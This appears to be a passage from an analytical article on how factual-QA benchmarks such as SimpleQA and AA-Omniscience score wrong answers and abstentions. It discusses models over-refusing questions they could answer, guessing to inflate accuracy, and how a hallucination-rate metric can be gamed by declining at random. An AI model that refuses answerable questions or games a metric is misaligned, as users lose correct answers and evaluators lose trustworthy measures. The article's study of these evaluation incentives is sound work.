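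The F-score discourages over-abstention by rewarding guesses, including some that are very likely to be wrong. A guess raised the expected F-score if its chance of being right was above 19% for GPT-4o, or about 4% for GPT-4o-mini. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had guessed at every question it declined and got one in five right, its F-score would have risen from 35.0% to 35.9%, but its selective accuracy would have fallen from 44.5% to 35.9% and its net score from −7.2 to −28.2.

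Wei and colleagues describe this flaw more mildly. They credit the researcher Adam Kalai with pointing out that the F-score encourages a model to guess whenever it is at least 50% sure. Their proof adds one attempt with even odds and shows that the expected F-score rises whatever the counts were before. The proof is correct, but it shows only that a 50% chance is enough, and by the condition p > F/2 a much lower chance will usually do. If each error cancels one right answer, a guess at even odds breaks even, and the harmful guesses are those with a chance of being right between F/2 and 50%.

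A break-even probability of F/2 implies a penalty of L = F/(2 − F) for an error. At the margin, the implied penalty was about a quarter of a point for GPT-4o and less than a twentieth of a point for GPT-4o-mini. It reaches a full point only for a model with a perfect score. As with the manager judged on ROI, the threshold depends on past results, and here the weakest models face the smallest penalties for their errors.

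Very different models can also get nearly the same F-score. Wei and colleagues point out that a model has an F-score of 30% if it answers every question and gets 30% right, and roughly the same F-score if it gets 19% of all questions right and 80% of those it attempts. The first model makes 70 errors per 100 questions, and the second makes about five. With L = 1, their net scores are −40 and about 14.

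### A penalty of nine

Wei and colleagues propose the net score, averaged over all questions, as an alternative without the loophole. With their example penalty of 9 per wrong answer, the total is positive only if the model gets more than 90% of its attempts right, and none of their eight models came close to that.

The SimpleQA paper concedes that the penalty would be somewhat arbitrary, and the choice changes the ranking. With a penalty of L = 1 point per wrong answer, o1-preview ranks first with −5.4 points per 100 questions. At L = 9 it falls to −390, and Claude 3 Sonnet ranks first with −168, mainly because it attempted only a quarter of the questions. Both scores at L = 9 are negative, so neither model is worth using for questions like these if errors are really that harmful.

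A high penalty also magnifies the effect of faults in the answer key. Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions as a check, and they estimate from the results that about 3% of SimpleQA is faulty, for instance because reputable sources disagree. A model that knew everything but was marked wrong on those questions would score 94 out of 100 at L = 1 and only 70 at L = 9.

The penalty is also of little use to a model that can't judge its own chances. Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in each answer. The more confident answers were right more often, but the models consistently overstated their chances, so a model that attempted everything it claimed to be 90% sure of would lose points at L = 9. The researchers also asked models each question 100 times and measured how often the most common answer came up. For o1-preview, that frequency roughly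 matched the chance that the answer was right. Its repeated answers therefore provided at least some of the information needed to set a sensible threshold, even if asking the model for a percentage wasn't the best way to get it.

### Two small models in 2025

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares gpt-5-thinking-mini with o4-mini, the model it replaced, using SimpleQA results from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The comparison shows how much accuracy alone can leave out. The last three columns are calculated from the published percentages.

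| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct given attempted | F-score | Net score (L = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 45.8 | 29.7 | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24.2 | 24.1 | −51 |

Only plain accuracy favors o4-mini. It gave two more right answers per 100 questions but also 49 more wrong ones. It is therefore the better model only if a wrong answer does less than about one twenty-fifth as much harm as a right answer does good, which is hard to believe for almost any use.

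OpenAI argues from this example that scoreboards based on accuracy alone motivate developers to build models that guess, and that benchmarks should penalize a confident error more than an admission of uncertainty. The table supports the claim about incentives, but it doesn't show that scoreboards caused o4-mini's behavior, because two generations of a model differ in many other ways. Kalai and colleagues tested what happens when a model is told the penalty for errors in advance.

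In 2024 OpenAI had explained a similar pair differently. GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini got about the same share of questions right, but o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, declined far more often. OpenAI suggested that reasoning might help a model detect gaps in its knowledge. Reasoning can't fully explain the difference, because o4-mini and the larger o3 also reason and almost never declined. OpenAI's training goals probably matter more. OpenAI reports that in training the GPT-5 models it tried to reduce hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) when the models rely on memory.

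The comparison also can't establish whether gpt-5-thinking-mini declines too often. If it had answered the questions it declined and got 20% of them right, its F-score would have risen from 29.7% to 32.4%, but its net score with L = 1 would have fallen from −4 to about −35. It was therefore too cautious by the F-score, but right to decline those questions as a group by the net score.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) defines the hallucination rate on SimpleQA as the share of questions answered incorrectly. This is the generalized risk from the last section, so the figure means little without the accuracy reported beside it. AA-Omniscience, a later benchmark, uses the same name for a different ratio.

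By then, larger models had outscored a program that always abstains. In OpenAI's results, gpt-5-thinking got 55% of questions right and 40% wrong, for a net score of 15 at L = 1, and o3 got 54% right and 46% wrong, for a net score of 8.

### A cleaner set of questions

Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) found in *SimpleQA Verified* that SimpleQA had repetitive questions, including 119 on the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and some wrong answers. They cut the 4,326 questions to 1,000, balanced the topics and corrected answers where they could. They also dropped questions that every leading model they checked got right, to keep the test hard. The new version is useful only as a test of memory, because models that can search the web get nearly everything right.

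Haas and colleagues kept the F-score as the official measure. The results for four of their 13 models illustrate what it combines. The net scores are again calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Attempted | Correct | Correct given attempted | F-score | Net score (L = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9 | 55.3 | 55.9 | 55.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 94.6 | 50.9 | 53.8 | 52.3 | 7.2 |
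| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5 | 19.2 | 54.1 | 28.3 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 27.8 | 28.7 | 28.2 | −41.3 |

Claude Opus 4 came second of the 13 models on selective accuracy, slightly ahead of GPT-5, although GPT-5 gave more than two and a half times as many right answers. Opus 4 came ninth on plain accuracy. Its F-score was almost the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash's, although Gemini 2.5 Flash made about four times as many errors.

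They also changed which responses count as errors and which count as abstentions. SimpleQA's original grading instructions treat a response that lists several possible answers without settling on one as incorrect, while the new instructions treat it as not attempted, so that a model can't gain by listing guesses. Such a response still earns no credit, but it no longer lowers selective accuracy because it is excluded from the denominator. The new instructions can therefore raise a model's selective accuracy without any change in its answers.

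### Telling the model to guess

On its *SimpleQA Verified* page, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reports the plain share of questions answered correctly, which it considers easier to interpret than the F-score. Since August 27, 2026, every question has also come with a short instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and tells the model that there is no penalty for being wrong.

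Epoch made the change because some models declined to answer far more often than others. Given the question alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% of the time, against 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Plain accuracy counts refusals as failures, so a low score could mean that a model knew little or was cautious. Epoch and a partner, Generality Labs, tried nine wordings and the bare question on 12 models before choosing one. Across the models Epoch re-evaluated, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%.

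When a model attempts every question, A equals N, so "correct", "correct given attempted" and the F-score are the same number. The net score rises and falls with that number whatever the value of L. Comparing models under this condition is the matched-coverage comparison that Zhang and colleagues recommend, with coverage set at nearly 100%. It is a good way to compare how much models know, because a model can't look better or worse by declining more questions than another.

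But Epoch's version no longer tests whether a model declines when it should, which was half the purpose of SimpleQA. A model that normally guesses when unsure and one that normally declines get the same score if their guesses are equally accurate. The instruction also sets L to zero, which few users asking a chatbot for a fact would want. Someone choosing a model to answer questions unsupervised would also need its error rate without the instruction.

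Asking the same questions with and without an instruction to guess could provide the missing evidence about over-abstention. Suppose a model declines 640 of the 1,000 questions when asked normally, and gets 160 more right when told to guess. If its other answers stay the same, it got 25% of the declined questions right. Declining them as a group was then correct if the penalty for an error, L, is 1 point, and a mistake only if L is less than a third of a point. Epoch collected both kinds of answer from the same models when it tested the different wordings, but it has since retired the scores measured without the instruction to guess.

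Scores have risen considerably since the benchmark appeared. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of SimpleQA Verified correctly, against 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all its other responses were wrong, Gemini 3 Pro's net score at L = 1 would be about 44. These figures predate Epoch's new instruction, so they aren't comparable with the scores Epoch now collects. Google has also released newer models since. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on a similar test of memory with 2,104 questions. It ranks models by plain accuracy, and GPT-5 mini again scored below o4-mini, at 16.0% against 20.5%.

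## AA-Omniscience: a hallucination rate that improves with every refusal

In November 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The benchmark's main measure is the net score that Wei and colleagues proposed for SimpleQA, with an error penalty of L = 1. But the company also ranks models by a "hallucination rate", which a model can lower by refusing questions it could answer correctly.

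### Three numbers for each model

*Announcing AA-Omniscience, our new benchmark for knowledge and hallucination* (2025) makes the same complaint as OpenAI about benchmarks that don't penalize wrong answers. It accepts that a failed attempt can be useful in some work, such as coding a new feature, but says a model should never make up a fact.

For the *AA-Omniscience* benchmark (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent writes questions from authoritative sources, then revises or drops the ambiguous ones. The researchers try each question on models from many labs to keep the set hard. The model under test has no web access and is instructed to answer only if it is confident.

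Another model sorts the responses into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. Artificial Analysis then calculates three numbers:

accuracy = correct / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

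index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The index is the net score per 100 questions, so attempting a question raises it on average if the chance of a correct answer is above 50%. In October 2026 the company renamed the index "net score".

Jackson and colleagues want the hallucination rate to measure how likely a model is to give a wrong answer when it lacks the knowledge to give the right one, which is a sensible thing for users to want to know. At launch, OpenAI's GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus 36%, so their knowledge was about equal. But GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Claude's was 48%. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 gave about 49 wrong answers and Claude about 31, which is why Claude led the index with 4.8 and GPT-5 scored about −10.

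The formula for the hallucination rate doesn't include correct answers. If Artificial Analysis added a thousand questions that every model answered correctly, every model's accuracy and index score would rise, but its hallucination rate would stay the same.

### Why a refusal beats a right answer

That property is also the problem. Suppose a model has given i wrong answers, out of D responses that weren't correct. Its hallucination rate is i/D, and it now meets one more question. There are three possible results:

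- If it answers correctly, the rate stays at i/D.
- If it declines, the rate becomes i/(D + 1).
- If it answers incorrectly, the rate becomes (i + 1)/(D + 1).

Once a model has made any error, declining a question gives it a lower hallucination rate under Artificial Analysis's formula than answering rightly or wrongly, even if the model is certain of the answer. By comparison, selective accuracy rewards some attempts, and OpenAI's hallucination rate on SimpleQA scores a right answer and a refusal equally.

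The table starts with a model that gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong, and declines 30. The other rows change its behavior or its knowledge.

| Change | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Selective accuracy | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20 | 30 | 40% | 71% | 30 |
| Declines 30 answers it knows | 20 | 20 | 60 | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| Learns 10 answers it got wrong | 60 | 10 | 30 | 25% | 86% | 50 |
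| Learns 20 answers it used to decline | 70 | 20 | 10 | 67% | 78% | 50 |
| Declines half its answers at random | 25 | 10 | 65 | 13% | 71% | 15 |

In the second row, the model makes the same errors as before and withholds 30 right answers, yet its hallucination rate falls from 40% to 25%. The rate falls by the same amount if the model instead learns the answers to ten questions it used to get wrong. If it instead learns the answers to 20 questions it used to decline, the rate rises sharply, even though the model is more useful and makes no new errors.

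The last row shows how easily a developer could exploit the rate. Declining at random lowers this hallucination rate without raising selective accuracy, so a model can improve the rate even if it can't tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

This happens because the formula assumes that a model couldn't answer any question it didn't answer correctly. That would be about right if models always gave the answers they knew. But when a model withholds an answer it knows, the question moves into the denominator and makes the model look more careful with questions it can't answer.

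Partially correct answers lower the rate too, because they count in the denominator but not as errors. A model that wasn't sure of the coal figure could round it to "25" and get the same hallucination rate as if it had declined. The index also scores partial answers and refusals the same, at zero.

### MiniCPM5-1B takes first place

Jackson and colleagues were aware of a milder version of this problem in the index. A model that declined everything would have scored zero and placed fourth of the 36 models they tested. They thought this case was rare in practice, because the two lowest attempt rates among those models were 42% and 65%.

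Six months later, the Chinese lab OpenBMB released such a model, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about one billion parameters. In September 2026 it had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. The next two models had rates of 12% and 13%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) explains that the model declined the vast majority of the questions. Its index was −1, compared with −70 to −89 for other models with fewer than two billion parameters.

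Its accuracy follows from these figures, because the three numbers are linked:

net score = accuracy − hallucination rate × (100% − accuracy)

An index of −1 and a rate of 1%, both rounded, are possible only if accuracy is about 1% or less. MiniCPM5-1B therefore got at most about 60 of the 6,000 questions right, and probably got somewhat more than that wrong.

On the discussion page for OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B*, a user asked why the model was beating far larger ones, including Anthropic's Opus 5, with almost no hallucinations. The user asked, "Is this a mistake?" and offered to add the record to the model's description. OpenBMB replied that it wasn't necessarily a mistake, but that many of the questions were beyond a model of this size, which could get a good rate by refusing often. It wrote that a good rate "can sometimes reward conservative behavior" and that people should read it together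 with accuracy and the share of questions answered. For this reason, OpenBMB had not advertised the result.

OpenBMB's answer is right, and to its credit, the lab turned down free publicity. The model does deserve its good index relative to its peers. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 0.8B, which scored −89, was right on at most about 6% of the questions and wrong on at least 88%. If MiniCPM5-1B would have done about as well by guessing, declining was the better choice unless a wrong answer subtracts less than about one-sixteenth of what a right answer adds. Artificial Analysis calls abstaining the more honest posture, which seems fair.

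MiniCPM5-1B doesn't deserve first place on the hallucination rate. The rank suggests that it is better than any other model at recognizing questions it can't answer correctly, but a program that always replied "I don't know" would have a rate of 0% and rank above it. That program would also beat MiniCPM5-1B on the index by one point, but it would be far behind the leading model in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 44. A model can score that high only by answering questions correctly.

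I see no sign in the record that OpenBMB was aiming for the rank.

OpenBMB says in its model card that it used reinforcement learning on factual questions, partly "to improve reliability", but doesn't mention a reward for refusing. The refusals may be a side effect of that training.

OpenBMB's next model, MiniCPM5-2B, answered more often, attempting 29% of the questions and answering 8% of the full set correctly (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Its hallucination rate was 22% and its index was −12. Compared with its smaller predecessor, it gave seven or eight more right answers per 100 questions and about 19 more wrong ones. The extra right answers may reflect more knowledge or only fewer refusals. MiniCPM5-2B is therefore the better model only if a wrong answer cancels less than about 0.4 of a right one, which may be true for someone who checks every answer anyway.

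### The leaders since October 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company dropped those that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had made public, and it corrected others and added new ones. Scores on the two versions aren't comparable. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists these leaders:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
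|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (max effort), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (lower effort), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

Each measure has a different winner. The formula that links the three measures implies that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and 22% wrong, a hallucination rate of about 69%. Fable gave nine more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, but also 17 more wrong ones, so it is the better model only if a wrong answer subtracts less than about half of what a right answer adds.

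Gemini 4 Argon, also from Google, has the lowest hallucination rate but isn't among the top three on net score, so its net score is at most 46. With a hallucination rate of 4%, its accuracy can't be much above 48%. It therefore gave at least ten fewer right answers per 100 questions than Carbon and only two or three fewer wrong ones. Argon would be the better choice if an error cancels more than about four right answers, as it might in medicine. At L = 1, Carbon is clearly better, although it ranks second on hallucination rate.

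MiniCPM5-1B has disappeared from the top of the list because Artificial Analysis has probably not retested it, not because the formula changed. The company's *MiniCPM5-1B* page shows no score on the newest version of its composite index. Many other models also lack a score. Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of model designs, found composite scores for only 15 of 87 models in early November.

### How refusals enter the Intelligence Index

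That composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, combines several benchmarks into one number out of 100 and gets far more attention than any of its parts. It uses AA-Omniscience's accuracy and non-hallucination rate (one minus the hallucination rate) as separate components, rather than the benchmark's net score. VentureBeat reported the weights for version 4.0, and Artificial Analysis gives those for later versions in its methodology.

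| Version of the composite | Weight of accuracy | Weight of non-hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (January 2026) | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 4.1 (June 2026) | 8% | 4% |
| 4.2 (September 2026) | 10% | 5% |
| 5.0 (October 2026) | 10% | 5% |

Version 5.0 introduced the new question set but didn't change either weight. The incentive to abstain changed in June, when accuracy began to count twice as much as non-hallucination.

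With two components, a right answer is worth something again. If accuracy has weight a and non-hallucination has weight h, an attempt raises the composite on average when its chance of success is above approximately

h / (a × (1 − accuracy) + h × (1 − hallucination rate))

For the model with 50 right answers, 20 wrong and 30 declined, this threshold was 91% under version 4.0 and has been about 63% since June. The composite now discourages far fewer worthwhile attempts, but the threshold still depends on the model's record. It is close to 33% for a model that declines nearly everything, about 58% for Gemini 4 Carbon and roughly 100% for Claude Fable 5.1, which would gain almost nothing on the composite by correctly answering another question it now declines. If Artificial Analysis divided errors by all questions instead, the same weights would set the threshold at one-third for every model.

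The non-hallucination component can matter a lot for small models, which get few points elsewhere. MiniCPM5-1B scored 17.9 on version 4.0. If its hallucination rate was already 1%, about 6.2 of those points came from not hallucinating. An earlier OpenBMB model, MiniCPM-V 4.6 1.3B, scored 12.7. Its AA-Omniscience index was −85, so it can't have gotten more than about 0.9 points from the same component. The difference between 6.2 and 0.9 is about as large as the newer model's entire 5.2-point lead. On version 4.2, MiniCPM5-2B got 3.9 of its 15 points from its non-hallucination rate and only 0.8 from its accuracy.

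Under version 5.0, a program that declined every AA-Omniscience question would score 5 points. For comparison, Mistral Large 4, a full-size model, has a total of 26 points in Raschka's gallery.

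## Telling a model how it will be scored

Artificial Analysis tells models to answer only if they are confident, but not how confident they must be. Its index sets the break-even probability at 50%, yet a model that answers only when it is 90% sure is also following the instruction. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) proposes stating the break-even probability in the prompt.

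They object to plain accuracy because it rewards guessing, the opposite fault to that of selective accuracy. In an earlier paper by the same researchers, OpenAI compared language models with students who guess when an exam question is too hard for them. OpenAI argues that even with more knowledge, no model will ever reach 100% accuracy, because some questions are unanswerable, but that a model can still avoid making things up by abstaining.

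### Two ways to state the same rule

Most benchmarks use a closed rubric, where the model doesn't see how its answers will be scored. An open rubric puts the scoring rule in the prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reproduces the wording that Kalai and colleagues used. Each question is followed by an instruction to abstain if the model's chance of being correct is below a threshold t, such as 75%, and the statement "Abstention is scored at 75% correct." At this threshold, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns 0.75.

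The earlier paper had stated the rule as a penalty for errors instead. The two versions are equivalent, as a little arithmetic shows:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for abstaining | 1 | 0 | t |
| After subtracting t from each | 1 − t | −t | 0 |
| After dividing each by 1 − t | 1 | −t/(1 − t) | 0 |

The last row is the net score, where L = t/(1 − t). Neither step can change which reply has the highest expected score, because each applies equally to all three outcomes. A credit t of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty L of 1, a credit of 0.75 to a penalty of 3, and a credit of 0.9 to a penalty of 9. In each case, t is also the break-even probability.

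The conversion from threshold to penalty is easy to get wrong. Moon points out that the earlier paper paired a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2 points, when it should have been 3. With a penalty of 2, answering is worthwhile when a model is more than 67% sure, so a model that was 70% sure would have been told to abstain even though answering had the higher expected score.

Kalai and colleagues also tried a consistency check, which abstains when two answers from the same model disagree. Under plain accuracy, the check can never gain points, and it loses one whenever it withholds a right answer. A developer who is judged on accuracy alone therefore has no reason to add it, even if it would remove many more errors than right answers. With L = 1, the check gains points if fewer than half of the answers it withholds are right.

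### Four models that should have stayed silent

Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of 2025 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. The table shows the scores Moon quotes from their article, converted to points per 100 questions. The last column repeats the results for the 90% threshold on the scale where an abstention earns 0.9.

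| Model | Net score at L = 3 | Net score at L = 9 | Points with a 0.9 credit for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −5 | −150 | 75.0 |
| Grok 4 | −17 | −119 | 78.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −20 | −101 | 79.9 |
| GPT-5 | −31 | −134 | 76.6 |
| A program that always abstains | 0 | 0 | 90.0 |

At both penalties, all four models would have scored higher by declining every question. The same results look much less alarming in the last column, which leaves out the division by 1 − t, because that division magnifies every gap tenfold when t is 90%. A reader comparing two open-rubric scores needs to know which scale each one uses.

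The scores also show roughly how often the models were wrong. At L = 9, Gemini 3 Pro must have answered between 17% and 25% of the questions wrong, and Claude Opus 4.5 between 11% and 20%, although both were instructed to answer only when at least 90% sure. Faults in SimpleQA's answer key can't explain much of this. If about 3% of the questions are faulty, as Wei and colleagues estimated, the faults lower a model's score by at most about 30 points at L = 9. At L = 3 they lower it by at most 12, which could account for Gemini's small deficit but not for the other three.

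These models attempted too much, the opposite of over-abstention. Stating the penalty led them to decline more, but they either misestimated their chances of success or didn't apply the threshold to those estimates.

### Do models follow a stated rule?

Earlier experiments had found that models follow such rules loosely at best, according to Moon's summary. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) told models the rewards and penalties for multiple-choice questions. Leading models refused more often as the penalty grew, but they didn't make the choices that would have earned the most points. They did better when the researchers posed the decision on its own, or split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected reward.

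In RiskEval, a test by Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), models abstained at nearly the same rate whatever the stated penalty. Applying a threshold to the models' stated confidence afterwards improved the scores, so that confidence contained some useful information about their chances of being correct that their decisions to answer or abstain didn't reflect.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models the threshold itself. Large models abstained more as it rose, but GPT-4o still declined 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. At that threshold a model should decline only questions it has less than a 10% chance of answering correctly, so GPT-4o was probably refusing many questions worth attempting. The researchers also found that a model's confidence predicts whether it abstains, and in one model they showed that confidence is a cause of abstention. A model can therefore decide whether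 to abstain based on its confidence, without using the threshold it was given.

Moon, an independent researcher, tried to separate these possibilities. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three stages of training in each of four families: OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Moon asked them 1,000 short questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which covers both well-known and obscure subjects.

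With Kalai and colleagues' 75% rule in the prompt, all 12 versions scored below zero, from −23 to −108 points per 100 questions. OLMo 3 declined 48% to 70% of the questions, depending on the stage, while Tulu 3 declined only 5% or 6%.

Moon then added a line telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average share of a 500-question subset that the 12 versions declined.

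| Prompt | No rule | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At the 75% threshold, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%, but the models still did not abstain more when the threshold was higher, as they should have. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

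Abstention had little room to rise from 93%, so the flat second row could be misleading. Moon checked this with eight other open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Four of them declined between 38% and 66% of the questions when the line was present, which left plenty of room for an increase, but the higher threshold raised their abstention by at most 3.4 points.

Individual decisions were also inconsistent. When the prompt lacked the "I abstain" line, models declined at one threshold and answered at a higher one on an average of 13.5% of the questions, and the final version of OLMo 3 did so on 40%. No fixed estimate of a model's chance of being correct could justify both decisions. Some of the reversals may be noise, or the stated threshold may have changed the model's estimate, so the reversal rate isn't a pure measure of disobedience.

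The wording of the instruction affected abstention far more than the threshold number did. The 75% rule led to 24% abstention when stated as a three-point penalty and 20% in the equivalent credit version. Two paraphrases led to 35% and 10%. Telling models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know, with no threshold, led to 55%.

### Giving the model its own chances

A model might ignore a threshold because it doesn't know how likely its answer is to be right. Moon tested this by supplying the probability. The prompt contained the model's earlier answer, a stated chance that it was correct, the rule again, and a request to either give the answer or abstain. If the stated chance is 80%, a model that follows the rule should answer at a 50% threshold and abstain at a 90% threshold.

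The 12 versions averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule perfectly. The result is hardest to interpret for Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, whose choices depended about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the stated probability. OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the stated probability and still barely responded to the threshold. The average rose to 0.18 when Moon removed the question and answer and left only an abstract choice, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding that models decide better when the decision is presented on its own.

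Qwen3-14B did better on this test, scoring 0.46, but the result didn't carry over to ordinary questions. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstention on real answers by only 3.4 points.

These models are small, so the results may not apply to larger ones. Moon gave the final versions from the four families 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, and none abstained detectably more at a 90% threshold than at 75%, whereas Kalai and colleagues' four models did. The larger models seem to respond to the threshold's value, though too weakly, while the smaller ones mostly respond to the mention of abstaining.

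### A threshold outside the model

If a model can't apply a threshold, a separate program can do it. In Moon's version, the model first had to answer every question. Moon then showed it each question and its answer in a new chat and asked whether the answer was correct, and the program read the probability the model assigned to "true". That probability is usually too high, so Moon adjusted it using questions with known answers, until answers rated at 70% were right about 70% of the time. The program then released only the answers whose adjusted probability was above the threshold.

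The table compares this method with the "I abstain" prompt on the same 500 questions. The figures are averages over the 12 small models. The net scores are per 100 questions and were converted from Moon's published results.

| Threshold | Method | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (L = 1) | "I abstain" prompt | 7% | 82% | 5 |
| 50% (L = 1) | Outside threshold | 46% | 71% | 18 |
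| 75% (L = 3) | "I abstain" prompt | 9% | 84% | 3 |
| 75% (L = 3) | Outside threshold | 17% | 82% | 5 |
| 90% (L = 9) | "I abstain" prompt | 8% | 81% | −5 |
| 90% (L = 9) | Outside threshold | 4% | 89% | 1 |

At the 50% threshold, an evaluator using selective accuracy would choose the prompt, which led by 11 points. But the outside threshold yielded more than six times as many answers and more than three times the net score. The prompt had made the models decline many questions that were worth answering at L = 1. The outside threshold did better mostly because it yielded more answers. At the same coverage, Moon found no clear difference in how well the two methods selected questions to answer.

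The advantage was statistically clear at the 50% threshold, uncertain at 75% and small at 90%. It also depended on adjusting the probabilities with questions similar to those in the test. When Moon adjusted them on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, the program answered 29% of the questions at the 75% threshold and scored worse than always abstaining. With the datasets swapped, it abstained too often but still beat the prompt at 50%.

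### Training on two thresholds

Moon also tried to train a model to follow the rule by fine-tuning the final version of OLMo 3 on 2,276 TriviaQA questions, using examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. For each example, the target was an answer if the model's adjusted probability exceeded the threshold, and "I don't know" if it didn't. The tests included thresholds that the model hadn't seen in training.

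The trained model answered 31% of the questions at the familiar 50% threshold, but only 17% at the 30% threshold, where it should have answered more. It answered 4% at the 60% threshold, 1% at 75% and none at 90%. At the 75% threshold, it should have given the right answers that had an adjusted probability above 75%, but it withheld about 94% of them.

The training examples probably contributed to this. Only 3.3% of those at the 90% threshold called for an answer, so the model was trained on one threshold where it should answer about half the time and another where it should almost never answer. The learned behavior was also fragile. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the model's coverage at the 75% threshold rose from 1% to more than 90%.

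A second version, trained on four thresholds, answered less often as the threshold rose and almost never reversed itself. It scored better than always abstaining at the unseen thresholds of 40% and 60%, but not at 75%. The same request for brevity removed its caution. It was also trained on 50% more examples, so the improvement may have come from more training rather than the additional thresholds.

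The original two-threshold recipe worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. At the unseen 75% threshold, the model's net score rose from −5 to 9 per 100 questions. This was a single training run tested on 500 questions, but it shows that OLMo 3's failure needn't be general.

### Asking for the answers a model withheld

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) use forced answers to check whether the questions a model declined were worth attempting. When a model abstains, they ask again and require its best guess. They grade this guess but still count the question as declined.

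The guesses allow two useful measures. One is the share of all wrong answers that the model withheld by abstaining. The other is the share of all right answers that it gave without being forced; the rest are right answers it needlessly withheld.

Zong and colleagues tested a prompt, also called I-CALM, in which they ask the model to state its confidence, tell it the payoffs and give it five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and an abstention earns 0.4. An answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 points on average, so under these payoffs a model should answer only when it is more than 70% sure.

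The table compares I-CALM with a simple instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain, using PopQA questions. The net scores, per 100 questions at L = 1, are calculated from the published results.

| Model | Prompt | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Errors caught | Right answers kept | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | "I don't know" | 29.0% | 78.0% | 87.7% | 46.8% | 16.2 |
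| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56.4% | 64.5% | 63.6% | 80.8% | 16.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | "I don't know" | 70.4% | 67.5% | 47.0% | 83.6% | 24.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 70.6% | 67.8% | 50.1% | 87.9% | 25.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | "I don't know" | 0.2% | 87.9% | 100.0% | 0.6% | 0.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 44.7% | 48.5% | 68.5% | 80.5% | −1.3 |

Llama 3 8B with the simple instruction had the highest selective accuracy, but it answered only one question in 500 and withheld more than 99% of the answers it would have gotten right. GPT-5 mini withheld more than half of its right answers under the same instruction and about a fifth under I-CALM.

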